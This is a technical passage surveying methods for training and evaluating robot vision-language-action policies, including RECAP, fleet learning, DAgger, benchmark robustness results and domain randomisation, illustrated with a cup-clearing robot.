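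PPO needs fresh attempts after each round of updates, because the updated policy differs too much from the one that produced the older data. Fresh attempts are easy to collect in simulation, but on a real robot each one can take minutes, and someone has to put the objects back afterward. Several groups have applied PPO to VLAs, but Amin and colleagues consider these approaches difficult to extend to real robots efficiently. PPO also needs the probability of each action. That probability is hard to compute for many recent VLAs because they use flow matching, which turns random numbers into an action chunk through a series of refinements.

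### Q-learning from images

Q-learning can reuse old attempts. It trains a network to estimate $Q(o, a)$, the return that follows if the robot takes action $a$ now and the best available actions afterwards. The estimate moves towards a target that combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next moment:

$$Q(o_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o_{t+1}, a')$$

The target doesn't depend on how the robot chose action $a_t$, so data from earlier policies remain useful. The algorithm can't find the maximum by trying every action, because a robot arm has infinitely many possible movements. The search for the maximum can also select actions whose values the network has overestimated, especially unfamiliar ones.

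In 2018, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues presented QT-Opt, a grasping system that did the search by sampling. It drew a batch of random movements, scored each one with the Q-network, drew another batch around the best of them, and executed the movement that scored highest. The network learned from camera images and about 580,000 grasp attempts by real robots. After training, the system succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects it had not seen before.

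QT-Opt showed that reinforcement learning from images could handle unfamiliar objects. But the arms only picked those objects out of bins, so the result is little evidence of how the method would cope with unfamiliar rooms or requests. Learning this single skill also required 580,000 attempts, which would take one robot more than 13 months at one attempt a minute, day and night.

### Advantage conditioning in RECAP

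Amin and colleagues designed RECAP, the training method behind π*0.6, to use old data without searching over actions or calculating their probabilities exactly. The VLA learns by supervised training from both good and bad attempts, with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than usual. When the robot is in use, the developers always set this input to "better".

The process starts with attempts at the task. A person labels each one a success or a failure, and may take over the controls to correct a mistake. The label determines the reward:

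$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A separate network learns to predict the return from the current images and the instruction, which gives the value function and therefore the advantage of each recorded action. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the improvement indicator $I$ is positive. Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. The VLA then trains on the objective

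$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, g) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, g)\right]$$

The first term trains the policy on the data as a whole, and the second teaches it how better and worse actions differ. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In practice, Amin and colleagues randomly omit the indicator during training instead of tuning $\alpha$.

A small example illustrates why this helps. Suppose the recorded attempts include 30% grasps by a mug's handle and 70% by its rim. If 80% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps have a positive indicator, positive handle grasps make up 24% of all attempts and positive rim grasps 14%. A policy that reproduces the positive attempts therefore chooses the handle in $24/38$, or 63%, of cases. The general form has an exponent $\beta$ that can strengthen the preference:

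$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, g)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, g)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $I$ is positive. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the 63% above, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 87%. The formula can only change how often actions already in the data occur. If no person or policy ever lifts a mug from below, the indicator can't introduce that movement. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on random variation and human interventions to find new solutions.

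They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then specialised it for each task. Practice on the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. In another experiment, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The shirt always started flat in the same awkward position, so the experiment tested whether practice could remove one known fault.

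On the simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues also trained the policy with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates better actions more strongly. Neither method improved much on the starting policy. The researchers say both methods had a slight advantage because the data came from RECAP's policies, which were better. But using this data also put PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO works best on its own recent attempts, and the researchers had to restrict its updates severely to keep training stable. The comparison is good evidence that PPO makes poor use of stored robot data, but it doesn't show how PPO would do with unlimited fresh practice.

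Amin and colleagues also ran their laundry policy for more than two hours in a new home, on items it had not folded before, but did not report a success rate for that run.

### Learning from a fleet's own attempts

RECAP can use corrections from people who watch the robot and take over, but correcting a fleet of a hundred robots this way would take a lot of human work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used human demonstrations and corrections only to prepare a starting policy. Up to 96 two-armed robots of the same model then improved a shared policy from their own attempts. Operators labelled each attempt a success or a failure and reset the table.

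The method imitates only successful attempts, and it uses failures to decide which parts of the successes need more practice:

1. The system stores recent successful attempts from all the robots.
2. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from near the end of the attempt. It leaves out the last third of a second, which may show only the aftermath.
3. It searches the stored successes for stretches with similar images and joint positions. A matching stretch may last up to twice as long as the failed one, so a slower success can still match.
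4. It selects the ten closest matches, adds a second of movement before and after each, and raises the chance that training will use them.
5. The policy trains to imitate the selected actions, and the robots receive the updated version.

Each stored action chunk has a priority $w$, and training draws chunks in proportion to their priorities. After each failure with a match, the priorities change:

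$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\, w_{\text{old}} + \text{share of the chunk inside a selected stretch}$$

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside a selected stretch, its priority rises to 1.44, while the priority of an unselected chunk falls to 0.44. The policy then practises the selected chunk more than three times as often as the unselected one. If the cup-clearing robot kept dropping cups at the counter's edge, training would concentrate on successful placements there.

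Imitating successes may not look like reinforcement learning, but the two are closely related. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = J \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g) \;\middle|\; \text{success}\right]$$

A small step towards imitating the current policy's successes therefore raises its success rate. For one small update under simplified conditions, Yu and colleagues prove this and show that giving extra weight to failure-prone stages raises the rate further. In real training, however, some of the stored attempts come from older policies, and the policy goes through thousands of updates.

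Yu and colleagues tested on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts per task on each robot. The table gives each task's success rate over all 120 attempts.

| Task | Training robots | Demonstrations only | Starting policy, after human corrections | After fleet learning | People using remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
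| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

On phone packaging, failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 attempts, which is too large a change to be luck. On flower arranging they fell from 2 to 1, which could easily be chance. Much of the final performance came from human corrections, which raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. Fleet learning then raised it to 97.3%. The comparison with people depends on the operator, since the six operators' success rates on phone packaging ranged from 25% to 95%.

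The starting policy scored 79.2% on phone packaging. With 16 robots, the full method raised this to 86.7%. Without the search for matching successes, the policy learned to imitate an even sample of all its stored successes, and its score fell to 64.2%. The guarantee for one small update therefore did not hold over a whole training run.

Small fleets could also lower the success rate. Success on phone packaging fell to 70.8% with eight robots and rose steadily with larger fleets. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and we cannot tell whether the variety of robots or the number of attempts mattered more.

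Yu and colleagues also compared their method with a version of RECAP, which reached 75.0% on phone packaging. They trained this version for one round with 458 newly collected attempts, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day. The difference in results may reflect the amount of practice as much as the method. *RL Token*, which trains a small network to adjust a frozen VLA's actions, reached 85.0% after about 40 episodes on one robot, though people intervened in around 40% of that experience.

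The fleet removed the need for expert corrections, but people still had to judge and reset thousands of attempts. It also needed software that let each robot proceed at its own pace, because a fault stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. The researchers estimate that waiting for all the robots before each update would have cut the number of attempts by two thirds.

### A new robot in familiar surroundings

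The study tested the policies on two robots that were not used in training, but it did not test them in new surroundings. All the training robots worked at one site, and the test robots were the same model. The T-shirts came in the same three colours in training and testing. Each task had its own policy and a single fixed instruction. Yu and colleagues claim only that the policies transfer between individual robots of one model, and leave other robots and a broader range of tasks to future work.

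Even that transfer is worth testing, because robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear. During the 96-robot run, some robots succeeded in most attempts while others failed in most. Corrections from a single robot could also make a policy fail on others, reducing success on the two test robots from 63.3% to 1.7% in stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's workstation and one operator's habits.

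A comparable study of the cup-clearing robot would justify some confidence that a policy will work on the next robot from the factory. It would not justify expecting the same success rate in a new customer's kitchen, where the table, light and cups all differ from the training site's.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation under shift

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addressed changes of this sort more directly. In simulation, it compared a VLA trained further by reinforcement learning with one trained further by supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation of demonstrations. The tests varied the scene's appearance, the task's objects and instructions, and how the task unfolded physically, for example from new starting positions.

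Reinforcement learning with PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions and physical changes. The two methods were about equally robust to changes in appearance, such as new textures. PPO also worked better than DPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods borrowed from language models.

The physical result fits the way each method collects data. A demonstrator usually takes a clean path to the cup, so the recordings contain few awkward positions. A robot that practises gets into awkward positions through its own mistakes, and the reward favours the actions that get it out of them. Practice at the same table doesn't prepare the robot for changes in appearance in the same way, because the images from every attempt look much the same.

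The findings come from simulated tasks, where PPO can run as many new attempts as needed, so they may not hold for RECAP or for fleet learning on real robots. They still give the developers of the cup-clearing robot a reason to handle different operating conditions differently. More practice may help with a cup that starts in an odd position. For a glass table under a lamp, the robot needs training images of glass tables under lamps, or at least of similarly varied surfaces.

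## How controllers fail outside the conditions they were trained on

When the cup-clearing robot fails in a new kitchen, the owner sees only that the cups are still on the table. The cause could be a small error that grew, a misleading cue, an inflated value estimate, a heavier mug than usual or an odd combination of ordinary things. Developers need to know which, because the remedies differ.

### Small errors that compound

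An imitating policy's errors can compound because each one may lead to states that no demonstration contains. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the task. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$. In the worst case, every step from the first mistake onwards costs the full 1. With $J$ for the expected total cost and $\pi^{*}$ for the expert, this gives

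$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + T^2\epsilon$$

If each step carries a 1% chance of a slip from which the robot can't recover, the robot spends an average of $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)$, or about 37, of 100 steps off course. A robot that corrects every slip immediately averages 1. The bound is informative only for small error rates, and here it gives 100, the length of the whole task. With a 0.01% chance of an unrecoverable slip at each step, the robot averages 0.5 steps off course in a 100-step task and 2.0 in a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length quadruples the number of steps off course.

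Unfamiliar surroundings make this worse by raising the error rate at every step. If the robot cannot recover from errors, a rate of 0.1% per step in the training kitchens lets it complete 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time. If strange lighting raises the rate to 1%, that falls to about 37%.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

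1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the system records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states.
4. The system adds the new examples to all the earlier ones, and the policy trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

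The policy now learns from the states it actually reaches. If $\epsilon$ is its error rate in those states, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot knocks a cup sideways, an expert can correct this in a few steps, so $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the cup breaks, no later action helps, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the original one.

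Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It is awkward to use on a real robot because someone has to choose actions for situations that another controller got into. The human takeovers in RECAP serve much the same purpose as DAgger's corrections. Both methods collect corrections only where the robot practises, so the training data doesn't include the mistakes the policy will make in an unfamiliar kitchen.

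An observer can recognise compounding error by when attempts fail. The robot's first movements look right, but then it drifts away from the demonstrated path, and long tasks fail more often than short ones. If someone puts the arm back on that path halfway through, the robot usually finishes the job.

### Compounding with continuous actions

The bounds above depend on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. That frequency is of little use for a robot arm, because motor commands are real numbers and a network will almost never match the expert's exactly. What matters instead is how large the difference is and whether it grows. If each step enlarges an error by 5%, an error of 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps.

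Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learned controller's errors can compound even when the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. For some of these systems, any smooth policy without randomness makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The result also covers reinforcement learning from a fixed set of expert recordings.

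The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose behaviour keeps that system stable but makes the other unstable. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so any policy that learns to imitate an expert from them will destabilise one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert.

This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid it. The policy can output several actions at a time, called an action chunk, or generate its actions with a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into an action by repeated refinement. Ordinary imitation also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In a simulation of a hard case, ordinary imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still.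 But all the learned policies ended up worse than a controller that did nothing. For systems that are unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in error.

Recording small deviations may be enough in milder cases. According to the analysis in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), developers can add random noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the data include corrections, without repeatedly returning to the expert as DAgger requires. The guarantee concerns deviations close to the demonstrated path. For example, noise of a few millimetres won't produce examples of what to do after dropping a cup.

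### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A policy can also fail from its first action because it relies on a cue that accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings but didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) named this problem causal misidentification. Goal misgeneralisation and ignored instructions, described earlier, can arise from similar coincidences in the training data.

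One common misleading cue is the robot's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. Suppose a demonstration lasts 100 steps, and the gripper closes once and opens once. A policy that always repeats the last gripper command matches the demonstration at 98 of the 100 steps, but when it controls the robot, the gripper starts open and never closes.

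The 98% figure is typical of the problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused policies have low error on recorded data but perform poorly once they are in control. Compounding error can produce the same contrast, so to tell the two apart, an observer has to change only the suspected cue. The policy has learned a shortcut if its behaviour follows the cue, or if its behaviour stays the same when something that should matter has changed.

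*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects and instructions in the simulated LIBERO tasks on which VLAs had been trained. One instruction was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left the movement almost unchanged. These are selected examples, but they show directly that the object's position, not its identity, guided the arm.

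Remedies are less well established than the diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues train policies for many possible sets of causes, then run those policies in the environment to find the right set, but they tested this only in simplified settings. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state to work out which features to hide from the policy, and applied their method to two simple control problems. These tests provide little evidence about whether either method would work for a VLA in a cluttered kitchen.

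### Overestimated values for missing actions

Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, also tends to pick actions whose values the network has overestimated. Suppose 20 possible grasps would each succeed half the time, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.69. Training then uses this overestimate as the target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps in the task.

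If a robot overestimates how well a grasp works but keeps practising, it tries the grasp, fails half the time and lowers its estimate. A robot that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't test the grasp, so its estimate stays too high. Overestimates are most likely for actions missing from the recordings, because the data contain no results that would correct them.

The *density ratio* measures how far a policy goes beyond its data. It compares how often the policy meets an observation and takes an action, $d_\pi$, with how often that pair occurs in the data, $d_{\text{data}}$:

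$$w(o,a) = \frac{d_\pi(o,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(o,a)}$$

Lifting a mug from below might make up 0.1% of the data but 10% of what the new policy does, a ratio of 100. An error of 0.5 in the estimated value of these lifts would then add 0.0005 to the average error on the data but 0.05 to the average error on the policy's own behaviour.

The *concentrability coefficient*, $C$, is the largest density ratio over all observations and actions. It limits how much worse the estimates can be in use:

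$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[w \cdot \text{error}] \le C \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\text{error}]$$

Some guarantees use the largest ratio for any policy the algorithm might choose, which is a stricter requirement. If the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. With camera images the ratio is very hard to calculate, since no two images are identical. Developers mostly use the ratio to think about coverage.

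Developers can easily spot this failure if they record the value network's predictions. If the network predicts a 90% chance of success before attempts that succeed half the time, it has overestimated the policy. Predictions that keep rising during training while measured success falls are an even clearer warning.

### Changed dynamics

Sometimes the images are familiar and the policy picks the action that worked in training, but the action now has a different effect. This is part of the reality gap, the term Paudel (2022) uses in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* for the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation has to work in the real world. Dynamics can also differ between two real kitchens.

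Suppose the cup-clearing robot nudges cups into line on the counter, and each nudge removes 90% of the remaining distance. A cup 10 mm out of place is 1 mm out after one nudge. On a counter with half the friction, the same policy pushes the cup twice as far, so it overshoots by 8 mm, and the next nudge leaves it 6.4 mm out on the side where it started. If the friction is 2.5 times lower than in training, the cup overshoots by 12.5 mm, then by 15.6 mm, and the error grows with each correction.

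Failures caused by unfamiliar physics begin after the robot touches or moves something, and they persist even if someone restores the familiar lighting and background. A tester can confirm the cause by changing the physics without changing the image, for example by putting water in an opaque mug. An alarm for unfamiliar images would not go off in this case, at least until something had visibly gone wrong.

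### Familiar factors in unfamiliar combinations

A policy may handle a clear glass and a glass table separately but fail when the glass is on the table. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a VLA could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, define a measure of how two changes interact. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their definition is a covariance, which simplifies to

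$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the combination is harder than the separate results suggest. If the robot succeeds in 95% of ordinary attempts and in 80% with either change alone, $\Delta$ is zero when the success rate with both changes is $0.8 \times 0.8 / 0.95$, or 67%. If the actual rate is 40%, $\Delta$ is negative. A tester can measure $\Delta$ only by running all four conditions (neither change, each change alone, and both).

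Training data contain few examples of combinations of factors, even when each factor is reasonably common. If clear glasses and glass tables each appear in 1% of training episodes, and do so independently, they appear together in 0.01%.

### How average scores hide the problem

If a policy always fails in a condition that makes up 0.01% of its training data, those failures lower its average success rate in training by only 0.01 percentage points. A validation set drawn from the same kitchens would include about one such failure in every 10,000 episodes. If the condition makes up 2% of deployment, the failures lower the success rate in use by 2 percentage points, which is 200 times as much. This factor is the density ratio, the condition's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training.

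Even the 2% may be misleading, because clear glasses on glass tables are concentrated in a few homes. They turn up there every day, so the owners would see a robot that almost never works.

### Measured drops on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tests, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny changes in where objects start. LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions of these tasks, and LIBERO-PRO also changes some of the tasks themselves.

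Fei and colleagues tested ten models under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. The table gives the average loss across the ten models and the success rates of three of them. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are widely used VLAs.

| What changed | Average drop, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Viewpoint of the main camera | 62 | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
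| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Background textures | 23 | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |

Changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose hurt performance most. Both would change constantly for the cup-clearing robot, because its view of the table and the reach of its arm depend on where it parks and how high the table is. A wrist camera helped a great deal when the viewpoint changed. It also explains some of the resistance to changed lighting. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts, but with both cameras blacked out they succeeded in almost none.

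Some of the smaller drops are weak evidence of robustness. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, so its tolerance of rewording there doesn't show that it understood the instructions. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The layout figure also combines two kinds of change, adding objects to the table and moving the target, and several models handled the first well but did much worse on the second.

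LIBERO-PRO reports worse results for moved objects. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task with OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, and the success rates of all three nearly collapsed when objects changed position or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other two in none. In a separate test that varied how far an object was moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded in some attempts up to about 0.4.

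The two benchmarks therefore give different results for changed layouts, with an average drop of 30 points in LIBERO-Plus and near-total failure in LIBERO-PRO. Part of the gap is probably due to LIBERO-Plus mixing easy and hard changes, and the distance the objects are moved may also contribute. The evidence on reworded instructions is inconsistent even within LIBERO-PRO. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as severely sensitive to paraphrases in their introduction, but they report apparent stability in their results and attribute it to overfitting. Neither benchmark is designed to vary weight or friction, so both leave changed dynamics largely untested.

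Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen sharply. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported an overall score of 87.8%, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, for a model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. When the starting pose was changed, the model scored 96.2%, so one of the two worst problems of 2025 is now among the best handled. Viewpoint changes and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved.

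Models still fail more often when conditions change. The ΔWAM model fails in 1.8% of the original tests and 12.2% of the changed ones, almost seven times as often. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training, so it failed about six times as often on the variants. π0.5 now scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 38% for moved objects on LIBERO-PRO, so a good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

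Small differences between published scores deserve little weight. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt at each of 1,506 tasks. With that many attempts, chance alone can move a score of 85% by nearly 2 points in either direction, which is about the difference between the scores of the ΔWAM model and π0.5.

### Adding recovery

If compounding error causes much of the drop in performance in unfamiliar conditions, teaching a policy to recover from errors should help there. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with the policy π0.5. They first trained it only on successful attempts. They then let it fail, used a motion planner to compute a correction from each failure, and trained the policy on these corrected attempts as well.

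The full method, AFIL, adds a second action generator trained on the failures. While the robot is choosing an action, AFIL steers the choice away from what the second generator produces. It steers weakly when the two generators produce similar actions, as they often do while the arm is still reaching for an object, and more strongly when the actions differ.

| Task in unfamiliar conditions | Successes only | With corrected failures | Full AFIL |
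|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cylinder of unfamiliar shape and colour | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| Stacking cubes in clutter | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Sorting unfamiliar fruit in clutter | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Each figure comes from 75 attempts, so the gains from correction are too large to be luck. They were also larger than in familiar scenes without clutter, where corrections raised the success rate for cube stacking only from 71.3% to 76.7%. But the corrected policy had about 1,000 more training examples than the original, and Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a policy given 1,000 more ordinary successes, so some of the improvement may come from having more data and not from the recoveries in it.

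*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left the VLA unchanged and added recovery separately. When a vision-language model detects a known type of failure, it activates a small policy that adjusts the VLA's actions. The researchers trained these small policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. They then swapped some of the objects, replacing a pumpkin with a tomato, a cable with a roll of tape and the usual soda cans with a tall one.

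Without recovery, the fine-tuned π0.5 policy averaged 10.0% success across the three tasks, with 30% on the tall-can task and 0% on the other two. With recovery, the average was 53.3%. Each task had only 20 attempts, and a policy with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 about 12% of the time, but the overall difference is large. The VLA was the same in both conditions, so it must have retained some useful skill with the new objects, although the vision-language model may also have supplied information about them that the VLA lacked.

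### More demonstrations of the same conditions

The obvious alternative is to collect more demonstrations. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) measured the effect of doing so on a real robot arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and inserting a plug. The unfamiliar conditions combined a new tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and random object positions, so the results don't show the effect of each change separately.

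With 50 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in 67.8% of attempts in familiar conditions and 52.2% in unfamiliar ones. Doubling the demonstrations raised the success rate in familiar conditions by 11.1 points, to 78.9%, but in unfamiliar conditions by only 2.2 points, to 54.4%. Each percentage comes from 90 attempts and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true gain in unfamiliar conditions could be larger or zero.

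Chen and colleagues also trained a version on the 50 real demonstrations plus 1,000 simulated ones. It did worse in unfamiliar conditions, where it succeeded in 41.1% of attempts. They then let this version practise in a simulated copy of the workspace, where it encountered its own mistakes. PPO raised its success rate in unfamiliar conditions to 67.8%, and their own method, which uses the simulator to identify the stage at which each attempt failed, raised it to 72.2%. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, but the improvement from practice exceeds it.

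## Widening coverage in simulation

Chen and colleagues' arm benefited from practice in a simulated copy of one workspace, but developers cannot copy every home the cup-clearing robot will enter. They can instead use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's appearance and physics during training so that a real home is more likely to fall within the range of conditions the policy was trained on.

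Widening coverage in simulation is meant to narrow the reality gap, the mismatch between simulation and the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trace the gap to badly set parameters, rendered images that lack the richness and noise of real ones, and effects that simulators leave out, such as wear and the flow of liquids.

The usual procedure has seven steps:

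1. Developers build a simulated robot, with simulated rooms and cups.
2. They make the real robot perform test movements, and adjust the simulated one until it moves the same way.
3. They list what remains uncertain or differs between homes, and give each quantity a range.
4. Many copies of the simulator run at once, each with its own values drawn from the ranges, and the policy trains on all of them.
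5. The developers test the policy in simulation, at the measured values and at values left out of training.
6. They run it on the real robot without further training.
7. They compare the results with the simulator's, correct the model or the ranges, and train again.

The number of copies in step 4 can reach tens of thousands. The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* reports 4,096 on each of eight graphics processors, or 32,768 in all.

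### Measuring the robot and choosing the ranges

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, give a clear example of step 2. They made a real arm follow wave-like commands, recorded its joint positions $q$ and velocities $\dot q$, and replayed the same commands in simulation. An optimiser then searched for the parameters $\xi$, such as joint friction and motor gains, that made the two recordings most alike:

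$$\min_{\xi} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\rVert^2 + \lVert \dot q_t^{\text{real}} - \dot q_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\rVert^2\right)$$

They also matched the simulated camera's position and lens to the real one.

Sometimes no parameter values will make the simulation match the recordings, because the model has the wrong form. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) found that two joints in each simulated finger bent by about the same amount, but in the real hand one bent before the other. They had to add a simulated tendon and pulleys to the model.

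For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first taking measurements to reduce uncertainty about the simulation's parameters, then randomising over the uncertainty that remains. If developers already have recordings from the real robot, they can also fit the whole distribution of parameters to those recordings, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses.

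Simulation parameters can depend on each other. Static friction, which holds a resting object in place, is never lower than the dynamic friction on a sliding one. According to *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the standard procedure draws the two values independently and lowers the dynamic value to the static one if it is higher. If both have the same range, half of all draws give two equal values. The bicycle's developers instead drew the dynamic value first, then drew the static value from the part of its range above that. They also found no clear benefit from randomising the motors' gains, so varying more parameters doesn't always help.

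### Training for the average table or the worst one

Let $J(\pi_\theta; \xi)$ be the policy's expected return in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. Domain randomisation maximises the average over a chosen distribution $p(\xi)$, while worst-case training maximises the return under the least favourable parameters in a set $\Xi$:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\theta} \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi_\theta; \xi)$$

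Suppose a cup stands too far back for the robot to grasp. The robot hooks a finger behind it and pulls it closer at speed $v$. When the finger stops, the cup slides on towards the edge of the table by

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². If the cup has 2 cm of room, a pull at 28 cm/s is safe when friction is at least 0.2, and a pull at 19 cm/s is safe down to 0.1.

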